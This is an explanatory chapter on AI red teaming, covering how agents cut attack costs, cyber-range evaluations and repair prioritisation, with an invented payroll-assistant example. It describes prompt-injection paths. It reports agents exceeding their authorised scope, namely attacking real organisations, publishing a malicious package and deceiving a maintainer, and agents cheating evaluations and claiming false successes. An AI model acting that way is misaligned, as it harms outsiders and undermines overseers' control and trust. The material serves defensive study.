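At the payroll company, such a team might have asked why the assistant needed to open the payroll file, who had approved the connection, and whether the clerk could report an odd answer. The invented exercise did not cover these questions. It started with a finished product and an outside thief, and its result would have been the same whether the company had connected the assistant to the payroll folder by mistake or after months of debate.

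Majumdar and colleagues present a framework but do not report trying it on a product. They acknowledge that conventional methods may not transfer well to AI, and that their approach needs cooperation between departments, which can be hard to arrange. A review this broad also has no obvious end, whereas the payroll team could stop once it had read the salaries. The company could hold the broader review before it connects the assistant to anything and run the emulation afterwards. If a manager says at the review that no outsider could reach the payroll file through the assistant, the red team can test that claim.

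## How automated attackers change the costs

The cost estimates for the payroll file assume that a person does most of the work. AI agents can now do much of it for the price of running a model. This makes some attack paths far cheaper but hardly changes the cost of others.

### Which costs fall

AI agents mainly reduce an attacker's labour costs. An agent can search a network for weaknesses, write code to exploit one, read the error message when the code fails, and try again. It helps less with things the attacker has to get from other people, such as a working password or a buyer for stolen bank details. It doesn't reduce the penalty for getting caught, and an attacker who rents a commercial model gives its developer a chance to notice the attack.

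Almost all the cost of a long conventional path is labour. Suppose the outsider could also reach the payroll file by breaking into a neglected test server, finding a saved password there, and moving through several more machines to the shared drive. A hired intruder would need 20 hours at $200 an hour, or $4,000. An agent would cost $150 in computing plus $50 for 15 minutes of the intruder's supervision. The table adds this path to the earlier ones. **All the numbers are invented.**

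| Path | Chance of success | Cost by hand | Cost ÷ chance | Cost with an agent | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | 30% | $500 | $1,667 | $500 | $1,667 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 10% | $200 | $2,000 | $160 | $1,600 |
| Search for exposed storage | 2% | $50 | $2,500 | $50 | $2,500 |
| Long route through the network | 15% | $4,000 | $26,667 | $200 | $1,333 |

Using an agent doesn't make the login cheaper, because the outsider still buys the password. It doesn't make the storage search easier either, because that was already automated. It makes the injection only slightly easier, because the outsider can't see how the assistant reacts, so the agent has little to learn from.

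Working by hand, this outsider would lose $1,000 on average on the long route, so they wouldn't try it. With an agent, that route ranks first instead of last. An outsider who tries every path now gets the file about 48% of the time instead of 38%, although the company's defences haven't changed.

In the earlier example, strengthening the login pushed the outsider towards the assistant. An outsider with an agent would attack the network instead, where an attempt is worth $2,800 on average, compared with $1,840 for the injection. But if the agent were noisy enough to add a 10% chance of being caught and losing $15,000, the network attack would be worth only $1,300, and the injection would again be the better choice.

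Easy retries help an attacker most on paths with many steps. Suppose a path has 32 steps and each works 80% of the time. With one try at each step, the attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing. With up to three tries at each, the chance is about 77%, provided the tries are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. A successful run would include about seven failures, and if defenders had a 10% chance of noticing each one, they would notice at least one about half the time.

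### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

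People chose the targets. The agents then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours on stealing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

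Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, judging from the speed, number and pattern of requests. The percentage is hard to interpret because it must measure something other than time. In the two examples, people account for only about 3% to 5% of the time if short estimates are paired with short ones and long with long.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that any penetration tester can download, and its own development work went into connecting them. The weaknesses Anthropic describes were also conventional. The agents sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, which created new work because somebody had to check the results.

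There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. It could see only the group's use of Claude, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it catches people who misuse them. There is also no comparison group, so it is hard to tell from a handful of intrusions among 30 targets whether agents did better than people would have. The account is better evidence that a well-resourced group can hand most of the routine work to agents than that an amateur could do the same.

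### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

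AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. AISI has stronger evidence of a trend from a larger set of shorter tasks. In February it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and both newer models have since exceeded that trend.

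The range was easier to attack than a real network. The model began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model could keep retrying failed steps. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

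### A harder range

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range it built with SpecterOps, the company where Van Tuyl works. AISI planted no attack path for the models to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network.

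Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

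Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this range. If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of seeing them would be less than 5%. They are weaker evidence about real companies. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users, cloud services or old systems. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first.

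In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both can be true because a company can have weaker computers than Zero Energy and still employ people who would notice 15 hours of probing.

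A criminal wouldn't pay $168 either, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the public can't buy them that way. An attacker would have to defeat the safeguards or use a model whose weights anyone can download. On AISI's tests in 2025, such models were six to ten months behind the best ones. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but adds that this doesn't predict whether these models will match more recent jumps in ability. A company that estimates an attacker's costs from what agents could do a year earlier will probably overestimate them.

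### Agents on the red team

The same abilities can help defenders find attack paths before attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise against a staging copy of the institute's research platform. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted other researchers' data.

AISI tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the source code. This was the easiest to start and produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method ended up taking the most human time. In the second, an agent worked on its own in the staging copy. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

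Both of the last two methods found a five-step path that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the path for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, excluding the time of the engineering, security and cyber teams.

In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials.

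Agents could help most where a system has too many combinations for people to try. The payroll assistant's ten tools can be combined into 165 pairs and groups of three. A three-person team might test a few of these in two weeks, while agents could try them all overnight. The team would then have to check any apparent successes carefully, since an agent may report a success that never happened.

### Attacks outside the agreed scope

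In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing internally how well they could exploit software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents should have had no internet access. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

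In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet use, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. They made repairs and allowed testing to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, an OpenAI alarm led to the discovery that the company's agents were responsible. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened in May and June.

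The incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

In four of the runs, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth run, a model reached one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had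 not noticed the attacks.

The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on, another reasoned that it was in a simulation after all, and the newest stopped. Anthropic is rightly cautious about reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

AISI had its own incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

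AISI later studied this behaviour in a simulation with no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and it warns that the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

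In OpenAI's own test, two of these models ranked in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. A red team therefore shouldn't choose an agent because of one good score for staying in scope.

### Containment and permission

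A human tester can usually tell when a target belongs to somebody else. The incidents show that an agent may fail to notice this, or may notice and continue anyway. The payroll company can authorise attacks only on its own systems, so an agent that breaks into a third party's website by mistake does so without permission.

Clear instructions help keep agents in scope but are not enough. AISI's prompt for the July runs listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but OpenAI (2026) points out that it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. In the later simulation, AISI stated that only the listed local systems were in scope, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

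The limits therefore have to be technical. The payroll team could run its agents on machines that can connect only to the fake accounts and the team's own addresses. Before starting, the team could check from those machines that nothing else is reachable. It should give invented companies only web addresses that it owns. If an agent needs a tool from the internet, a person can download it first.

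Someone also has to monitor the agents while they work. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for the test might have caught the agents sooner. OpenAI's experience suggests that the person with authority to stop an exercise should hear about every unexplained connection, even those that seem harmless.

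When an automated attacker asks for permission, a person needs to answer. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked before it attacked, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If nobody is available to answer, the exercise should block the action.

### Whether the thief would have done the same

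An agent can stay within scope and still imitate the attacker poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test, whereas a data thief in the same position would have looked for something to sell. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents didn't improve their scores, because many already had the answer and wrongly assumed that the scoring would also check how they had found it.

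The agents also rarely gave up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The payroll thief would abandon a path once it cost more than it was likely to earn. An agent that scans thousands of addresses after its first target fails also takes a risk that would worry a thief who could go to prison.

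Some agents cheat by skipping the attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. In the payroll exercise, an agent might find a copy of the fake payroll file in the red team's notes and report success. A real thief could not have obtained the file that way, but the team would have to read the log to find out what the agent did.

The payroll team could make the agent's choices more realistic by giving it the thief's budget of a few hundred dollars, a fixed number of tries and an instruction to stop when a path no longer looks worthwhile. The team could also end a run as soon as the defenders respond. To imitate the 2025 espionage group, it could have a person approve each move to a new stage, as the group did.

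The choice of model also affects what the test shows. If the strongest available agent finds a ten-step route to the payroll file, the company has learned that the route exists, but not whether this thief could find it. The team could repeat the test with a model the thief could get, leaving its usual safeguards on, and record which model it used and what the run cost.

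## Deciding what to fix after an exercise

The payroll company's red team read the salaries by combining an engineer's password, an injected email and a gap in a mail rule. A separate scan found a library rated "critical" because it was outdated, on a server that holds only public help pages. If the company makes repairs in order of severity, it will fix the library first, even though nobody knows of a way to get from that server to the payroll file.

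Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of everyday security as increasing the resources a successful attack requires, ideally to far more than the attacker would gain. By that standard, the company should rank each repair by how much it increases the minimum resources an attacker would need to succeed by any remaining path.

### What the thief would do next

After the exercise, the team estimates the cost of each known path and divides it by the chance of success. **These numbers are invented too.**

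| Path to the payroll file | Cost ÷ chance |
|---|---|
| Any employee's password, then an email to the clerk's assistant | $900 |
| A document from outside that the assistant reads, with the figures leaking through an image address | $1,400 |
| The clerk's own password | $1,700 |
| A long route through the network | $4,000 |

The company then works out what each repair would leave. For simplicity, it assumes that security keys stop all password theft.

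| Repair | Paths it closes | Cheapest path left |
|---|---|---|
| Update the library | None | $900 |
| Apply the mail rule to internal addresses | None, but the thief needs another way to get the file out | $1,100 |
| Require a security key for every login | Both password paths | $1,400 |
| Stop the assistant from opening the payroll folder | Both assistant paths | $1,700 |
| Security keys and the folder restriction | All but the network route | $4,000 |

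The security keys raise the thief's cost by $500 on their own, but by $2,300 once the folder restriction is in place. The company therefore has to recalculate the ranking after each decision, and should compare combinations of repairs as well as single ones.

It also has to consider the effort and drawbacks of each repair. Changing the mail rule might take ten minutes, so it is worth doing even though it achieves little. The folder restriction is free to set up, but the clerk loses the assistant's help with payroll.

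Even $4,000 is far below the $20,000 the file is worth to this thief, so the attack would still pay. The company could work on the network next, or make the file less valuable by storing the bank details somewhere else.

Severity ratings are still useful for flaws that the team hasn't connected to any path. The library might be the first step of an attack that nobody has thought of, so the company should update it eventually.

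### Steps that several paths share

The folder restriction works well because two paths depend on the same permission. In a larger system, software can search an attack graph for steps that several paths share. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) does this for a Windows network by calculating betweenness, a measure of how often a step lies on the shortest routes between other steps. Of the graph's 48 nodes, the two with the highest scores were logging in as an administrator with a certificate and copying the key that protects the network's login tickets.

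Restricting who can do these two things would break more attack chains than repairing any single entry point. Turning off a vulnerable name-lookup feature at the start of one path took little effort but left parallel paths open. A flaw rated "medium" also moved up the list because the graph showed that it began a path to control of the whole network.

*Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) seems to give the opposite advice. It simulated each repair by setting the chance of exploiting a flaw to zero and recalculating the graph. Repairs near the start of a path reduced the total expected impact most, though a single repair did not generally close every route to a target.

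This result comes partly from the measure used. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) explains that attackers are less likely to reach later steps, which lowers the expected impact there. A company with one entrance may do best to guard it, but the payroll company has many, since anyone can email it and every employee has a login. There are only a few ways to open the payroll file.

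A company might also want the smallest set of repairs that blocks every known path. *Graphene* (2023) looks for a set of flaws that touches every link in the graph. This problem is NP-hard, so the software approximates the answer. The payroll company doesn't need to touch every link, because breaking each path once is enough.

Broad permissions are a common kind of shared step. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon describe "identity snowball" attacks, in which an intruder on one computer uses the privileges of whoever is logged in there to reach other computers. Their system uses attack graphs to help administrators manage security settings across a large network. An assistant that serves everyone through one powerful account creates a similar problem, but an attack graph can only rank steps that someone has included in it.

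### When to harden a classifier

Some repairs change the model itself. Training a classifier to resist altered inputs usually makes it less accurate on normal ones, so a bank considering this for its fraud classifier needs to know how much accuracy it can lose before the training does more harm than good. Raff and colleagues calculate this limit by comparing the cost of errors with and without the training.

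Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. A normal error costs *c*<sub>n</sub> and a successful attack costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its average cost per input is:

**c<sub>n</sub>(1 − p)(1 − A) + c<sub>a</sub>p**

The hardened model makes errors on a share 1 − *A* + *z* of all inputs, including attacks, so its average cost is:

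**c<sub>n</sub>(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c<sub>a</sub>p(1 − A + z)**

When both kinds of error cost the same, dividing by that cost leaves 1 − *A* + *pA* for the ordinary model and 1 − *A* + *z* for the hardened one. They break even at:

**z = pA**

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets 495 normal ones wrong and misses all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

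Attacks often cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake, which an honest customer may repay but a fraudster may move abroad. Setting the two costs equal and solving for *z* gives the general break-even:

**z = c<sub>a</sub>pA ÷ (c<sub>n</sub>(1 − p) + c<sub>a</sub>p)**

If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as a normal error, the tolerable loss of accuracy rises to about 48 points, so the bank could accept a model that is right only 47% of the time. No bank would use that model, which suggests that the formula leaves out something important.

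It leaves out several things:

- It has one cost for all normal errors, although blocking an honest customer's card and missing an ordinary fraud are different mistakes.
- It treats *p* as known and fixed, but fraudsters may give up on the classifier once it is harder to fool, and attack something else.
- It ignores the cost of hardening. Raff and colleagues say robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.
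- It assumes that hardening works very well. Raff and colleagues' text says that all attacks on the hardened model fail, while their equation lets attacks succeed as often as normal errors occur.

The last assumption is too generous for at least one widely used method. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, trained an image classifier with and without attacked examples. This adversarial training reduced accuracy on normal images from 93.07% to 82.60% and raised accuracy under a gradient-based attack from 2.25% to 51.59%, so the attack still worked almost half the time.

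With these figures, hardening costs 10.47 points on normal inputs and gains 49.34 points on attacked ones. If 1% of inputs are attacks, it pays only when a successful attack costs at least 21 times as much as a normal error. The formula from Raff and colleagues would put the threshold at about 13 times. With equal costs, attacks would have to make up 17.5% of inputs. (An image test can't give the right figures for a bank, but the bank could repeat the calculation with its own.)

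The bank may also have cheaper ways to reduce *p*. Raff and colleagues suggest making people register before they can query a model, adding hand-written rules, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand to estimate how common attacks are.

Hardening a model can help more when combined with monitoring. Without a detector, every gradient-based attack in 100 trials by Eykholt and colleagues eventually succeeded, but hardening the model raised the average number of queries from about 7 to 21. When they added a detector for very similar queries, it caught 59 of 100 attacks on the ordinary model and 93 of 100 on the hardened one, where attackers needed more tries. An attacker who put enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones could still succeed almost every time, but needed many more queries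 to do so.

Raff and colleagues reserve hardening mainly for governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer attackers a high reward, and companies whose models go into other people's products. The case for hardening is particularly strong when customers can take the model apart. It is weaker for the payroll assistant, because the company rents its model and can protect the file with a permission.

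### Flaws that nobody can fully repair

No setting will completely prevent the assistant's model from following injected instructions. Sinha and colleagues compare such flaws with Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that also has no general fix. These processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early, and attackers can exploit those predictions to read private data.

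The industry has responded to Spectre by blocking specific attacks where possible, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and relying on several layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They advise treating an unrepairable weakness as a class and recording each specific attack separately, much as conventional security has one catalogue for types of weakness (CWE) and another for individual flaws (CVE).

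The payroll company would therefore keep the weakness "the model may obey text from strangers" permanently open in its records, with the engineer's email listed as one example. It can close the example when that wording stops working, but it shouldn't mark the whole weakness as fixed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues are more optimistic, and hope that prompt injection will become less of a threat, as buffer overflows have. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold and overwrites what lies next to it, which can let an attacker run code. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s. They still occur, but layers of protection and safer design now prevent much of the damage.

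The comparison with buffer overflows is imperfect because software can check whether data fits in a block of memory, but it has no equally clear test for whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction. Prompt injection currently looks more like Spectre, because the weakness comes from a feature that makes the product useful. Safer design can still help, as it did with overflows, if the software around the model limits what a successful injection can do.

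The payroll company can make several repairs at once. It can remove the assistant's access to the payroll folder, block the component that reads outside documents from contacting the internet, and require the clerk's approval before any attachment leaves her account, even for an internal address.

The red team then has to test again, with new attacks as well as the old one. Microsoft attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models in repeated rounds, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce a new risk. For example, the payroll company's security staff want a log of everything the assistant reads, to help trace future attacks. If that log stores the full text, it will contain salary figures from email and may be easier to steal than the payroll file.

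### Measuring progress

Suppose the company restricts the folder, introduces security keys and repeats the exercise six months later. It might compare the two exercises like this, again with invented results.

| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the file | 6 working days | Not reached in 10 |
| Cheapest known path (cost ÷ chance) | $900 | $4,000 |
| Attack steps that raised an alarm | 1 of 5 | 4 of 7 |
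| Time from the first alarm to the right response | No correct response | 3 hours |
| Known paths closed | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Each measure can mislead. The time to reach the file depends on the team's skill and on what it remembers from the last exercise. The number of steps that raise alarms may go up because the team was noisier. A company can easily inflate the number of closed paths by splitting one path into three or closing several that no thief would use. The cost of the cheapest known path is harder to inflate in this way, but it relies on estimates.

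Attack success rates need similar care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when these rates measure a system's safety at all. If the injection's success rate fell from 24% to 4%, the company would need to know that both teams used comparable wording, counted success the same way and got their emails in front of the model equally often.

### What a failed attack proves

A path may still exist even though the second team didn't find one. The team's failure should reassure the company more if the team would probably have succeeded against a company that was still badly protected. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much.

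Suppose a team reaches its goal at 90% of badly protected companies and 10% of well-protected ones. It fails at 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, so a failure multiplies the odds that a company is well protected by nine. If the team instead succeeds at 90% and 85%, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a team's failures are informative.

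These rates are illustrative, and the payroll company doesn't know its own team's rates. It could learn something about them by planting a known weakness before an exercise and seeing whether the team finds it.

Rarer failures are harder to rule out with a fixed set of prompts. Kaur compares a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 458 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of ten. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, even 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds by a factor of about 1.3. If it is below roughly 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

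The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the test resembles real use. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently would break the second assumption. Attackers also search for the rare input that works, so a low failure rate on typical prompts may offer little protection against them.

Results also go out of date. The supplier may change the model, or an administrator may restore the assistant's access to the payroll folder for a new manager, which would reopen the path that starts with an outside document. The company can turn some findings into automatic checks, such as a nightly test of that permission and a repeat of the injection attempts after every model update. People need to review any new tool or connection, because the old checks won't cover it.

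### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises and 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on security theater, which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

The evidence from the six red-teaming exercises is mostly about how the tests were run and what followed. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to repeat whatever attack was easy. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led a company to withhold its model. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the team found.

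*Security practices in AI development* (2025) goes further, arguing that the theater interpretation fits how AI companies respond to public concern, which is to acknowledge a danger and point to work already under way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites other researchers who think red teaming can't effectively assess or reduce the harms that arise once people use AI in society.

Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, replies that the critics are right about the flaws, but that these don't show the tests are nearly worthless. Testers can calculate in advance which claims a test could support, and make only those. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) also accepts much of the criticism and proposes public red teaming by third parties. Majumdar and colleagues point to "violet teaming", which combines looking for weaknesses with working on solutions.

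Feffer and colleagues note that an internal team may hesitate to recommend blocking its employer's product. Outside testers would help with this problem, but the researchers add that outsiders often have no power to block the product. Feffer and colleagues want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met criteria set in advance, what repairs followed and what other tests the product has had. Their questions for red teams also cover who is responsible for each repair and how anyone will check that it worked.

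The payroll company could meet these requirements in a page or two. If the report recommends the folder restriction but nobody is required to carry it out, the exercise will have documented the problem with the engineer's password but left the file where it was.

Showing that exercises reduce breaches is harder than showing that they find weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations at Microsoft, but give no figures for breaches before and after those operations. Comparing companies that run exercises with companies that don't could mislead in either direction. Companies that run them may have fewer breaches because they have more money for security in general, or more breaches because they started when criminals were already attacking them. Better monitoring can also make a company report more breaches, because it notices attacks it used to miss.

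A large company with many similar products could run a fairer test by choosing at random which products get exercises first, then using the same monitoring to count successful attacks on those products and on the ones still waiting. The test might need many products or several years because serious breaches of any one product are rare.
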